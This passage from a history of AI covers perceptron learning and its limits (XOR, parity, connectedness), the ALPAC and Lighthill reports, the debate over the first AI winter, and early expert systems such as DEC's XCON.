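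Treat the weights and bias as a single arrow, w, which starts with zero length. Suppose there is another arrow, of length 1, that gets every example right by a margin of at least γ. Each correction moves w at least γ further in the direction of this ideal arrow, so after k corrections w has moved at least kγ that way. But the rule corrects w only after a mistake, when the correction does not point the same way as w. Each correction therefore adds at most R² to the squared length of w, where R is the length of the longest input, and after k corrections w is no longer than R√k. An arrow cannot reach further in any direction than its own length, so kγ ≤ R√k, which gives

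k ≤ R²/γ²

For "or", R² is 3 and the best possible γ is 1/3, so the rule can make at most 27 corrections. It needed four.

Minsky told an interviewer that he had not believed the theorem at first, but he later accepted it. In *Perceptrons*, he and Papert objected that it guaranteed very little. A real machine has a finite number of settings, so it could also find a good one by trying them all. The learning rule's value therefore depends on how much faster it is, and they showed that for some geometrical tasks its running time grows even faster than exponentially with the size of the image. The theorem also applies only if a good setting exists.

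### The claims of 1958

The press learned about the perceptron two years before Rosenblatt published the theorem. In July 1958 he and the Office of Naval Research presented the project in Washington, with a simulation on an IBM 704. The program classified 100 squares by whether they were on the left or right of its field of view, and got 97 right. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the eventual machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

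The newspaper attributed more limited, though still bold, predictions to Rosenblatt himself. He reportedly said that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names and, after one more step that he called difficult, translate speech instantly. In his laboratory's magazine, Rosenblatt (1958) announced a machine that would identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". When the *New Yorker* asked him what the machine would not be able to do, he replied "Love", and then "Hope. Despair. Human nature, in short" (reprinted in Dobson and Mosteirin's *perceptron*, 2025).

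The demonstration was a very easy test. A square on the left lit up photocells on the left, so the program only had to learn which photocells went with which answer. Olazaran points out that it could not have told squares from triangles of similar size if they had been scattered over both sides. A simple perceptron grouped images by how much they overlapped, and a square on the left does not overlap with a square on the right. Murray (1961), in *Perceptron Applications in Photo Interpretation*, reported from the same laboratory that the Mark I could learn to recognise simple shapes, but only if each shape appeared in nearly the same place every time.

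Rosenblatt admitted in 1962 that his simplest perceptrons had no capacity for "pure generalization", by which he meant recognising a shape in a part of the image where the machine had never seen it. He listed fifteen open problems, including how to train earlier layers of connections and how to separate a figure from its background. He also complained that reporters had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds". Olazaran therefore thinks the usual charge that Rosenblatt made exaggerated claims misses the point. Rosenblatt did exaggerate to the public about future machines, but he didn't exaggerate to his colleagues about the one he had.

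### Why one unit cannot compute exclusive-or

The best-known limit of the perceptron involves a function called exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose that a single threshold unit could compute it, with weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b. Each of the four possible inputs then sets a condition:

- (0, 0) must give 0, so b ≤ 0
- (0, 1) must give 1, so w₂ + b > 0
- (1, 0) must give 1, so w₁ + b > 0
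- (1, 1) must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the conditions for (0, 1) and (1, 0) gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Adding those for (0, 0) and (1, 1) gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These cannot both be true, so no such weights exist. Rosenblatt's rule, applied to exclusive-or from the same starting point as before, soon falls into a loop. The perceptron gets all four examples wrong in turn, and the four corrections bring the weights back to their values at the start of the loop.

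A single unit can compute 14 of the 16 possible functions of two inputs, all except exclusive-or and its opposite. The share it can compute falls quickly as inputs are added. It can compute 104 of the 256 functions of three inputs, but only 1,882 of the 65,536 functions of four, which is less than 3%.

Two hidden units are enough to solve the problem. The first, h₁, switches on if at least one input is on, and the second, h₂, switches on only if both are:

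h₁ = 1 if x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 > 0, otherwise 0

h₂ = 1 if x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 > 0, otherwise 0

output = 1 if h₁ − h₂ − 0.5 > 0, otherwise 0

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Total at the output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |

Researchers knew that one-layer networks could not compute exclusive-or years before the 1969 book, though popular histories often present this as the book's discovery. J. K. Hawkins used the example to illustrate the limits of such networks in a 1961 review that Olazaran quotes. Hawkins added that networks with several layers could compute any logical function, but that nobody had found a general way to train the intermediate layers.

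The Mark I could in principle have computed exclusive-or. It had a layer of association units in front of its trainable weights, and two of these could have acted as h₁ and h₂ if the random wiring had happened to be right. To find out what such a machine could never do, someone had to work out what the association units could contribute.

### Order, parity and connectedness

Minsky and Papert's main contribution was a way to measure this. In their definition, a perceptron has a set of fixed features, each of which is a yes-or-no test of the picture, like an association unit. The perceptron answers yes if

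α₁φ₁(X) + α₂φ₂(X) + … > θ

where X is the picture, each φ is a feature with the value 1 or 0, each α is a weight and θ is the threshold. If features could be anything at all, one of them could simply be the right answer, and there would be nothing to study. So Minsky and Papert limited how many points of the picture each feature could depend on. They called the largest such number the perceptron's **order**. The order of a task is the lowest order at which some perceptron can do it, with any weights and as many features as it likes.

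Some tasks that look hard have a low order. A figure is convex if it has no dents or holes, meaning that no point outside it lies on a straight line between two points inside it. A perceptron can check this with one feature for each set of three points in a line, rejecting the figure if the outer two points of any set are inside it and the middle one is not. Each feature depends on only three points, so the order is three for a picture of any size.

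Parity is the question of whether the number of lit points is odd. With two points it is the same as exclusive-or. With n points its order is n, so at least one feature must depend on every point in the picture. The proof, in outline, has three steps:

1. Suppose a perceptron computes parity with features that each depend on at most k points. Moving the lit points around does not change whether their number is odd. We can therefore average the perceptron's total over every possible rearrangement, and the average will still be above the threshold for odd numbers and not above it for even ones.
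2. This average depends only on the number of lit points, m, and it is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. For example, a feature that tests whether two particular points are both lit contributes m(m − 1)/n(n − 1), which has degree two.
3. As m goes from 0 to n, the average has to cross the threshold n times. A polynomial of degree k can cross a given level at most k times, so k must be at least n.

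Each association unit in the Mark I received signals from at most 40 of the 400 photocells. The machine therefore could not have judged the parity of a whole image, whatever its weights and however many association units of the same kind were added.

Even when a perceptron has the features it needs, the weights can be unmanageable. A perceptron can compute parity with one feature for every possible group of points, where each feature switches on when every point in its group is lit. The feature for a group of j points then needs a weight of (−2)^(j−1). With 20 points, the perceptron needs more than a million features and weights as large as 524,288 in magnitude. Minsky and Papert argued that for some tasks on pictures of more than about 20 points, no simple analogue device could store the necessary range of weights.

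A figure is connected if all its lit points form a single piece. Minsky and Papert first showed that a perceptron cannot detect connectedness if each of its features covers only a small area. A figure made of three long horizontal bars, one above another, helps show why. At each end, a short link joins the middle bar to either the top or the bottom bar. If both links go up, the bottom bar is separate, and if both go down, the top bar is, so the figure is connected only if one link goes up and the other goes down.

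Let s be the perceptron's total minus its threshold when both links go up. Moving the left link down changes the total by p, and moving the right link down changes it by q. No feature is large enough to cover both ends, so moving both links changes the total by exactly p + q. The right answers require s ≤ 0, s + p > 0, s + q > 0 and s + p + q ≤ 0. These are the same four conditions as for exclusive-or, with different letters, and they cannot all be true.

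Later in the book they extended the result to features that can depend on points anywhere in the picture. The number of points that some features must depend on grows without limit as the picture grows, so connectedness has no finite order. On a grid of 100 by 100 points, some features would have to depend on many hundreds of points each.

An ordinary computer program can do both tasks easily. To test connectedness, it can start at one lit point, mark its lit neighbours, then their lit neighbours, and so on, and then check whether any lit points remain unmarked. Minsky and Papert used this contrast with the perceptron to argue for step-by-step computation. David Block, reviewing the book in 1970, replied that people are bad at these tasks too. Nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. This is a good defence of the perceptron as a model of human perception,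 which is what Rosenblatt intended, but it doesn't help an engineer much if they need the right answer.

Block's other reply was that supporters had seen the simple perceptron as "a temporary handhold" on the way to larger networks. The exclusive-or network, for example, can be enlarged to compute parity for any number of points. Hidden unit h₁ switches on if at least one point is lit, h₂ if at least two are, and so on. The output unit adds h₁, subtracts h₂, adds h₃ and so on, which gives 1 if the number of lit points is odd and 0 if it is even. With 400 hidden units, each connected to every photocell, a network could compute the parity of any image the Mark I's photocells could register. The theorems about order do not rule this out, because they only cover perceptrons whose features depend on a limited number of points.

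### The "sterile" remark

The book barely discusses networks with many trainable layers. Minsky and Papert acknowledged that "a universal computer could be built entirely out of linear threshold modules", so they knew that such networks could represent whatever a computer can compute. They doubted whether anything interesting could be said about these networks, especially about how they might learn.

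Minsky and Papert praised the one-layer perceptron for its simplicity and its "intriguing learning theorem", but they saw "no reason to suppose that any of these virtues carry over" to networks with more trainable layers. They still considered it important research to explain or reject their "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". Perhaps, they added, someone would discover "some powerful convergence theorem" or a profound reason why there could not be one.

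Minsky and Papert offered this as a conjecture for others to test, with no theorem to support it. Olazaran reads the careful wording less charitably, as protection in case somebody did find a way to train many-layered networks. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls the remark "the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology". Part of it was right, since backpropagation, which later made it practical to train hidden layers, has no general guarantee as strong as Rosenblatt's theorem. But Minsky and Papert were wrong to suspect that the work would be fruitless without such a guarantee, as today's AI systems are built from many-layered networks.

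### Why researchers left neural networks

In the standard story, the book ended neural-network research. Minsky encouraged this version himself, telling the *New Yorker* in 1981 that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons up to 1969, "but our book put a stop to those". Papert later parodied the story in *One AI or Many?*. In his version, an "artificial" sister grows jealous over research money from Lord DARPA, named after the Pentagon's research agency, and Minsky and Papert are the huntsmen sent to kill her "natural" sister.

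The dates in Olazaran's history do not fit this story well. Two of the three main American groups he follows had given up on neural networks about three years before the book appeared.

Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University invented its own learning rule for one-layer networks in 1960. In 1962 Widrow described a way to train two layers. It adjusted the first-layer units that needed the least change to correct the output, and adjusted the second layer only if that failed. This worked on a network of three units feeding a fourth, but the group never found a general method. Widrow told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". By the mid-1960s he was having much more success using the one-layer rule in antennas that could tune out interference, and he stopped working on neural networks.

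Charles Rosen's group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) had the same difficulty. With threshold units, a wrong output does not show which hidden unit caused the error. The group was also running out of money. In about 1966 it hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach its members the programming language of symbolic AI, and it later built a mobile robot called Shakey.

Rosenblatt carried on, but he could not raise enough money for the large machines he wanted. Symbolic AI had a richer sponsor in the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), which by one estimate that Olazaran cites provided about 75% of American funding for AI in the ten years from 1964. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research told Olazaran that his office could offer $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions. Denicoff was certain that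 Rosenblatt had already failed to attract more money well before *Perceptrons* came out.

Rosenblatt's Cornell colleague Richard O'Brien remembered the sums differently. At a tribute in 1971, he said that Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year in grants only a few years earlier. He blamed the later shortage on the Mansfield Amendment, which restricted the Pentagon's research budget for 1970 to work of direct military relevance. O'Brien was speaking much closer to the events than Denicoff, who recalled them some twenty years later but had worked for the main sponsor. Neither blamed Minsky and Papert for the shortage.

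Still, their criticism may have done damage before 1969. Minsky had argued with Rosenblatt at conferences since the late 1950s, published objections to perceptrons in 1961 and advised the SRI group as a consultant. *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (Minsky and Papert, 1967), funded by ARPA, had already presented part of their analysis. Papert wrote in 1988 that "some hostility" lay behind their research, and that they were motivated in part by a belief that money was being wasted on perceptrons.

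The book probably also discouraged newcomers. Stephen Grossberg, who was then working on neural networks at MIT, recalled Minsky and Papert's "dampening effects" on the field. But Teuvo Kohonen in Finland, Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan and others continued neural-network research through the 1970s, often closer to neuroscience and psychology than to AI.

Olazaran goes further and argues that nothing in Minsky and Papert's case was compelling in itself. He thinks they won because they could link their criticism to symbolic AI, which had ARPA's backing, and to the fast-improving digital computer. This reasonably explains how a guess about many-layered networks came to be treated as a proven result. But it doesn't apply to the theorems, because no amount of money or support would have produced weights that let the Mark I compute parity. His evidence about who left, and when, is convincing regardless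 of this theory.

Rosenblatt died in a sailing accident on 11 July 1971, his 43rd birthday. He had been working on a perceptron called Tobermory, which he hoped would see, hear and speak. Marshall Yovits, who had funded him at the Office of Naval Research, doubted that a larger machine would have achieved much before modern microchips arrived, so limited computing resources may also have held the work back.

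Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron whose features each depend on a limited number of points cannot compute parity or connectedness on a large enough picture. This is a limit on what such a perceptron can represent, and it still holds. Their view of many-layered networks was a guess about a limit on what training could achieve. The best evidence for it was that several capable groups had tried and failed to train hidden layers, which showed that the problem was hard but not that it was unsolvable.

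## Two critical reports: machine translation in 1966 and British AI in 1973

Minsky and Papert assessed perceptrons on their own initiative. In the same period, government bodies that funded research also commissioned assessments. Two famous ones are an American report on machine translation from 1966 and a British report on AI as a whole from 1973. Both dealt mostly with programs whose dictionaries, rules and facts people had written by hand. The best-known technical argument against machine translation was already six years old when the American report came out.

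### "The box was in the pen"

In 1949 the mathematician Warren Weaver suggested that a computer could work out the meaning of an ambiguous word by looking at enough of the words on either side. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, called this a prejudice. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, imagined a short story in which a boy called John looks for his toy box and finds it, which makes him happy. One sentence of the story is "The box was in the pen." Suppose that "pen" can mean only a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play. Every competent reader chooses the enclosure, but Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" could do so. His argument went like this:

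1. The surrounding words do not settle the meaning. Readers choose the enclosure because they know how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are, and no dictionary or program gave a computer that knowledge.
2. To give a machine all the knowledge of this kind that it might need, someone would have to supply it with "a universal encyclopedia". Bar-Hillel thought this idea "utterly chimerical".
3. Even an encyclopedia would not be enough, because people know endlessly many facts by inference. Anyone who knows that a room has exactly eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. Nobody had seriously proposed a way to make a machine draw such inferences when a person would.
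4. A machine therefore could not match a qualified translator unless a human editor corrected its work.

Bar-Hillel admitted that he did not know how often such sentences occur, and that a whole scientific article might not contain one. But if they occurred at all, a human editor would still be needed. He also warned against judging progress by the number of possibilities a program had ruled out. He estimated that a twenty-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible English renderings. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three options for each of the other four, only 3⁴ = 81 renderings remain. He expected the rest of the work to take many times the effort already spent, even though the job would look almost finished, and he expected a few per cent never to be solved. Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote that the quality of fully automatic translation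 "will never approach that of qualified human translators", even for scientific texts.

Large language models now routinely choose the right sense of words like "pen" in passages like this one. Bar-Hillel's first premise still holds, since the choice does depend on knowing something about the sizes of things. His second premise, that people would have to write this knowledge down for the machine, was wrong, because a language model picks it up in training. A network can predict text about toys, boxes and playpens more easily if its weights reflect what fits inside what, so training adjusts the weights to reflect this. The same process supplies many of the inferences in his third premise. Weaver was wrong that the words around "pen" are enough alone, but a model already trained on a vast amount of other text can make good use of them. Bar-Hillel had little faith in methods of this general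 kind, and his full survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), has a section criticising the "overestimation of statistics".

His claim about professional quality is harder to settle than his claim about "pen". A translation can get the sense of every word right and still miss a joke or a legal nuance, and how close a model comes to a professional depends on the languages, the kind of text and the judges. But his argument for a permanent gap no longer works. Nobody had the resources to write the encyclopedia by hand, and he mistook this for a limit on all possible programs because he saw no other way for a machine to get the knowledge.

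### What the ALPAC committee measured

The US Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA had paid for research on machine translation for about a decade when they asked for advice. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) first met in April 1964 under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), compared machine translation with the alternatives on cost, speed and quality.

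The largest system the committee examined was at an Air Force base in Ohio, where a computer translated about 100,000 words of Russian each working day and human editors then corrected the output. The committee compared this system with three kinds of human translation.

| Source of translation | Cost per 1,000 words | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force computer, with human editing | $36 | 109 days on average, 44 for urgent documents |
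| Air Force staff translators | $40 | No figure |
| Air Force contractors | $33 | Usually 65 days, plus 1.3 days per 1,000 words |
| Joint Publications Research Service, a government agency using freelancers | $16 | 50 pages in 15 days |

The costs are not quite comparable. The agency's price is per 1,000 words of English, while the others are per 1,000 words of Russian, which usually becomes longer in English, so the table makes the agency look somewhat cheaper than it was. On the other hand, the $36 for machine translation leaves out overheads and the cost of the computer, while the agency's price included its overheads. A faster computer would not have changed the result much, because human editing and reassembling the pages, with their figures and equations, made up more than 70% of the cost of machine translation.

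To judge translation quality, the committee relied on a 1965 study that tested how well people understood different English translations of Russian scientific documents. The table shows how much worse readers did with the Air Force computer's translations than with ordinary human ones.

| Version | Accuracy | Speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, unedited | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
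| Physics, edited | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, unedited | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, edited | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

Readers could therefore learn a good deal from even the unedited machine translation, but editing did not make it as good as a human translation. In ALPAC's own test, editing the computer's output took as long as translating from scratch.

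The committee also printed four systems' translations of the same article on space biology. One system turned guinea pigs into "maritime piglets". Another produced "cages of different fabrics" where the article meant cells of different tissues, because the Russian words can mean either. These mistakes resemble the problem with "pen" but are easier to fix, because a glossary for biologists would give the right meaning nearly every time. The committee noted that a 1954 demonstration had produced more readable English, such as "TNT is prepared from coal." The organisers had used simple or selected sentences, and the committee called early results of this kind "deceptively encouraging".

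The committee's verdict was partly economic. It found no shortage of translators. The government's agency had about 4,000 under contract and used around 300 in an average month. The government spent roughly $13 million a year on translation of all kinds, and had spent some $20 million over ten years on machine translation and related research. Even a working system would have saved little. The members wrote that they might have felt differently if the need had been pressing. Their figures are good evidence that machine translation was a poor bargain in 1966, but much weaker evidence about what it could eventually do.

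The committee was more cautious than Bar-Hillel on that question. It saw no "immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation, but acknowledged that nobody could rule out a sudden success. Victor Yngve, who worked on machine translation at MIT, told the committee he was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible, but that it needed basic knowledge nobody yet had.

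ALPAC recommended spending in two areas. One was computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, which the committee wanted agencies to judge as a science and not by its usefulness to translators. The other was practical improvements to translation, including computer aids for human translators. In a West German military test, translators without a computer-made list of a document's technical terms took an average of 66% longer than those with one. Before publication, reviewers worried that agencies would read the report as a reason to stop funding computational linguistics as well, and Pierce added an estimate that research on a reasonable scale needed $2.5 million to $3 million a year.

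American funding for machine translation dried up, according to Haigh's Communications of the ACM column on the 1970s. Writing in *Science*, Nelson (1967) found only a few American institutions with projects left, including the University of Texas, Georgetown University and the CIA. The translation company Pangeanic notes that work also continued at Wayne State University. The reviewers had reason to worry about the wider field. Hutchins (1996) points out in a retrospective on the report that most funded research on language processing at the time aimed at full-scale machine translation, so there was little else for the money to support.

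### Lighthill's three categories

In Britain, applications for AI research grants were increasing, and Brian Flowers, the head of the Science Research Council, wanted an outsider's opinion. He asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluids. Lighthill, who had no experience of AI, described his survey as a personal view after two months of reading and discussion. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, cites an expenses estimate for 39 full days at £12.60 a day. The council published the survey with comments by four other scientists, in a volume now usually called the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

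Lighthill divided the field into three categories:

- **A, advanced automation.** This research aimed to have machines take over particular jobs, such as reading printed characters, assembling products or working out the structure of chemicals.
- **C, computer-based study of the central nervous system.** Researchers built models of the brain and mind and compared them with findings from biology and psychology.
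- **B, building robots, also called the bridge.** This covered machines and programs that imitated human abilities such as hand-eye coordination, conversation or chess without doing a useful job. Its main justification, as Lighthill saw it, was what it could contribute to A and C.

He thought A and C had achieved respectable results, though fewer than their researchers had hoped for. In category A, he called machine translation the most notorious disappointment, citing the American committee's findings. He criticized category B most harshly, arguing that it had failed to connect A and C, and that without it there was no single field of AI to fund. He expected A to merge with engineering and C with psychology and biology over the next 25 years, while B lost prestige and then money.

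### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill's main technical criticism was that researchers had failed to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion, the very rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. If a program has to find a sequence of n actions that solves a problem, with ten choices at each step, there are 10ⁿ possible sequences. The table assumes a computer checks a million sequences per second.

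| Steps | Sequences | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.1 seconds |
| 10 | 10 billion | 2.8 hours |
| 20 | 100 billion billion | 3.2 million years |

Faster hardware helps little. A computer a thousand times faster would still need about 3,200 years to look 20 steps ahead, and in any fixed time it could look only three steps further than the slower one.

The usual remedy is a heuristic, a rule of thumb for deciding where to look. The computer scientist Roger Needham, who largely agreed with Lighthill, gave the example of looking for a letter from the research council in the file marked with the council's name. If a heuristic cuts ten choices at each step to the two most promising, 20 steps produce 2²⁰ sequences, or about a million, which the computer can check in a second. But the heuristic may discard the best choice.

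Lighthill accepted that heuristics worked, but he objected that they came from people. He argued that a program succeeded only when its programmers had put in a great deal of human knowledge about a particular kind of problem, so the intelligence was theirs. Chess programs, for instance, had reached the standard of an English county club player by scoring positions with a formula built from human expertise. He praised Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, a program that could discuss blocks on an imaginary table and carry out orders to move them. But a large computer could barely sustain a slow conversation about those blocks, and Lighthill expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent the same methods from working on a much wider range of subjects.

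The arithmetic is correct, and limited resources do constrain any program that tries every possibility. But it does not show how good heuristics can become, or that people have to write them. Lighthill, like Bar-Hillel, saw that knowledge was essential but underestimated the ways a machine might acquire it. AlphaGo's networks, for example, learned from games of Go which moves were worth exploring.

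Lighthill's forecasts were more careful than his critics sometimes acknowledged. He refused to speculate beyond 2000, and he correctly endorsed the view that general systems able to learn and to handle a large body of knowledge were unrealistic in the twentieth century. He was less perceptive about chess. He described the success of one approach to computer chess as "relatively modest", but almost 25 years after he finished his survey, Deep Blue used essentially that approach to beat Kasparov.

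### The replies and the reason for the report

John McCarthy, in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, objected that the three categories left out AI's own scientific aim, to study how to represent information and solve problems, whether the solver was a person, an animal or a machine. He argued that a chess player has to look ahead whether its parts are neurons or transistors. He also denied that the combinatorial explosion had taken researchers by surprise. He said they had known about it from the beginning and usually used heuristics to reduce it, although some had briefly been too optimistic about general-purpose heuristics.

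Lighthill had cited automatic aircraft landing as a task that ordinary engineering did better than AI. McCarthy replied that those systems had radio signals to guide them and a straight, clear runway. He said a machine that had to find a dirt strip by sight and avoid the cows on it would need AI. His point was that an easy version of a task is a poor test of methods meant for a harder one.

McCarthy still thought the field deserved some criticism. He complained about papers that announced a computer had done something new without explaining how, and about colleagues who promised too much for each new general scheme. He judged AI research "only moderately successful".

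Donald Michie, who had founded the research group at Edinburgh, complained in the published symposium that Lighthill had not asked leading American researchers, including McCarthy and Minsky, for their opinions. Lighthill listed them as sources only because he had read their work. Michie also objected to the name "building robots" for category B, because robots were laboratory equipment for testing theories of intelligence, as wind tunnels are for testing theories of flight. Nobody, he argued, would call wind tunnels the link between aircraft design and the study of birds. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland similarly proposed that B should stand for basic research. He conceded that much British work in the area was about seven years behind the main American laboratories, though Michie disputed this.

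Michie had an obvious interest in the outcome, and he had helped create the picture of the field that he was attacking. Agar points out that an earlier report by Michie had drawn the field as a dumbbell, with automation at one end, brain research at the other, and a bridge between them marked with a question mark. Agar concludes that Lighthill must have taken his scheme from that report, directly or indirectly.

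Agar's more important finding is that the research council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, although it presented the survey as independent. Edinburgh had been pressing for an expensive American computer, and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) mentions the council's concerns about cost. Haigh writes more bluntly in his Communications of the ACM column that the purpose was to justify withdrawing funds from Michie's laboratory. Agar adds that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems, so he may have needed little persuading to criticise category B. This doesn't affect the arithmetic of the combinatorial explosion, but it makes the survey's negative tone weak evidence of what an impartial expert would have concluded in 1972.

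### Was there a first AI winter?

Many histories describe the years from 1974 to 1980 as the first AI winter and give Lighthill much of the blame. The case for this is strongest in Britain. The online edition of the *Lighthill Report* says that the academic establishment and the research council lost confidence in AI for almost a decade, until plans for a new national programme in 1982. In a 1982 letter that Agar quotes, Lighthill claimed instead that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish while Michie moved to the sidelines. Neither account gives yearly spending, which would be the best way to check.

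In the United States, funding came under pressure for a different reason. Haigh reports that in 1973 Congress barred ARPA, the field's main American sponsor, from paying for work without a direct military purpose. Until then the agency had supported a few favoured laboratories, chiefly at MIT and Stanford, without formal competition, but its grants now came with more conditions. Haigh thinks any slowdown was worst at these elite laboratories, whose members were also the most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs, so their experience could easily have been taken for that of the whole field.

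He sets this against the membership of SIGART, the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). It nearly tripled, from 1,241 in 1973, when Lighthill's report came out, to 3,500 by mid-1978. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, so general growth in computing does not explain the increase. By 1978, one ACM member in eleven belonged to the AI group. The term "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in books during the 1970s, after a pause in the mid-1960s, a period many histories regard as a golden age.

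These figures measure different things. Membership reflects interest more than funding, and some members probably worked mainly in other fields. Word counts are even weaker evidence, because a book attacking AI uses the term as often as a book praising it. The cuts at elite laboratories show what happened to some of the largest budgets, but not whether smaller grants elsewhere made up for those cuts. A year-by-year total of AI spending in several countries would come closer to settling the question. Haigh describes his figures as only a first step.

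On this evidence, interest in AI as a whole rose in the 1970s, so the field did not have a winter then. But machine translation in the United States lost most of its funding after 1966, and British AI probably had a bad decade. The winter after the 1980s boom is much less disputed.

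## Expert systems and the winter after 1987

Lighthill had complained that AI programs succeeded only when people put a great deal of their own knowledge into them. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford University, made this his method. His group interviewed specialists and wrote their knowledge as rules for programs that became known as expert systems. Companies and governments spent heavily on these systems in the mid-1980s, but much of that funding had ended by the early 1990s.

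Feigenbaum's first system, Dendral, worked out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements. A later one, Mycin, diagnosed blood infections. His group then removed Mycin's medical rules and kept the part that drew conclusions, so that others could add rules for other subjects. According to Haigh's Communications of the ACM column on the boom, Feigenbaum maintained that a few hundred well-chosen rules were enough to match a highly skilled professional.

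### Three rules and one order

Engineers call the part of an expert system that matches rules to facts its inference engine. Suppose a computer maker uses these three invented rules:

1. IF a disk drive has no place AND no cabinet has a free slot, THEN add a cabinet with two free slots.
2. IF a disk drive has no place AND a cabinet has a free slot, THEN put the drive in that slot.
3. IF a disk drive is in a cabinet AND has no cable, THEN add a cable and connect the drive.

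A customer orders two disk drives, A and B, and a processor that comes in a cabinet with one free slot, but forgets the cables. At each step the engine finds every rule whose conditions are true and applies the one with the lowest number.

| Step | Rules that match | Rule applied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | Drive A goes into the first cabinet, which is now full |
| 2 | 1 (for B), 3 (for A) | 1 | The order gains a second cabinet |
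| 3 | 2 (for B), 3 (for A) | 2 | Drive B goes into the second cabinet |
| 4 | 3 (for A and B) | 3 | Drive A gets a cable |
| 5 | 3 (for B) | 3 | Drive B gets a cable |
| 6 | None | None | The program stops |

The finished order contains a cabinet and two cables that the customer needs but did not ask for. Anyone reviewing the order can trace the second cabinet to rule 1.

The same rules easily go wrong. If the customer also orders a tape drive, the program leaves it without a place or a cable and stops as though the order were complete, because no rule mentions tape drives. If the company starts selling a cabinet that holds only tape drives, rule 2 will put disk drives in it until an engineer adds a condition. Rule 1 needs a condition too, because otherwise an empty tape cabinet will still count as a free slot, and the program will never add the cabinet that the disk drives need.

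### XCON at Digital Equipment Corporation

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let customers choose their own components, so most of the computers it sold were one of a kind. Many orders lacked an essential part or combined parts that would not work together. Staff checked the orders by hand, which caused delays, and DEC had failed to write an ordinary program for the job. In December 1978 John McDermott and a colleague from Carnegie Mellon University offered to build an expert system instead, which McDermott called R1 and DEC called XCON.

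XCON at first configured only one model of computer, the VAX-11/780. A typical order had about 90 components, chosen from 420. *R1* (John McDermott, 1980) reported that XCON had 772 rules in June 1980. Only 480 of them were about configuration, the number histories usually give for the first release. The rest held general knowledge that XCON needed to use those 480.

On average, three rules could follow any given rule, and an order took about a thousand steps. A program that explored every path would have faced the combinatorial explosion Lighthill described. XCON avoided it because the conditions in its rules were so specific that, for nearly all of the job, any rule that matched was a correct next step. It had to try alternatives only when arranging one group of modules. A typical order took two and a half minutes of computer time.

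In late 1979 DEC tested XCON on 50 recent orders. Six specialists examined the results and found 12 mistakes, all of which McDermott and DEC's engineers could easily fix. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports that XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, with 95% to 98% accuracy.

DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Middlesex University gives an earlier figure of $25 million for XCON. DEC sold computers and software for AI, so it had a commercial reason to advertise a success. It kept using and extending XCON for years, which is better evidence of the program's value than either figure.

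Haigh reports that by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems. Even if each cost $150,000 a year, a generous guess, the total would be under $9 million, far less than the claimed savings. DEC could afford this because it sold complicated machines in large numbers. A company that hoped to save $2 million a year could not have employed a team a quarter of that size.

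### Getting the rules and keeping them right

In *The Formative Years* (1981), John McDermott described how he had collected XCON's rules. DEC's engineers taught him the basics over several days and gave him two manuals. Within a few months he had a prototype of about 250 rules that could configure simple orders, and he guessed that it contained half the knowledge it needed. He then showed its output to specialists, who pointed out mistakes. When they explained a mistake, they usually mentioned several new, related facts, and each became another rule. After five months he had about 750 rules, so the special cases had needed about twice as many as the basic task.

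Researchers called this problem the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Specialists were busy and expensive, and they often could not say what they knew until they saw a program get it wrong. Configuration was a fairly easy case, since manuals already listed many of the constraints. McDermott also admitted he had been lucky. He and DEC had nearly started with the PDP-11, an older range of computers with more than ten times as many components and vaguer rules about combining them. If they had, he thought, DEC would probably never have adopted the program.

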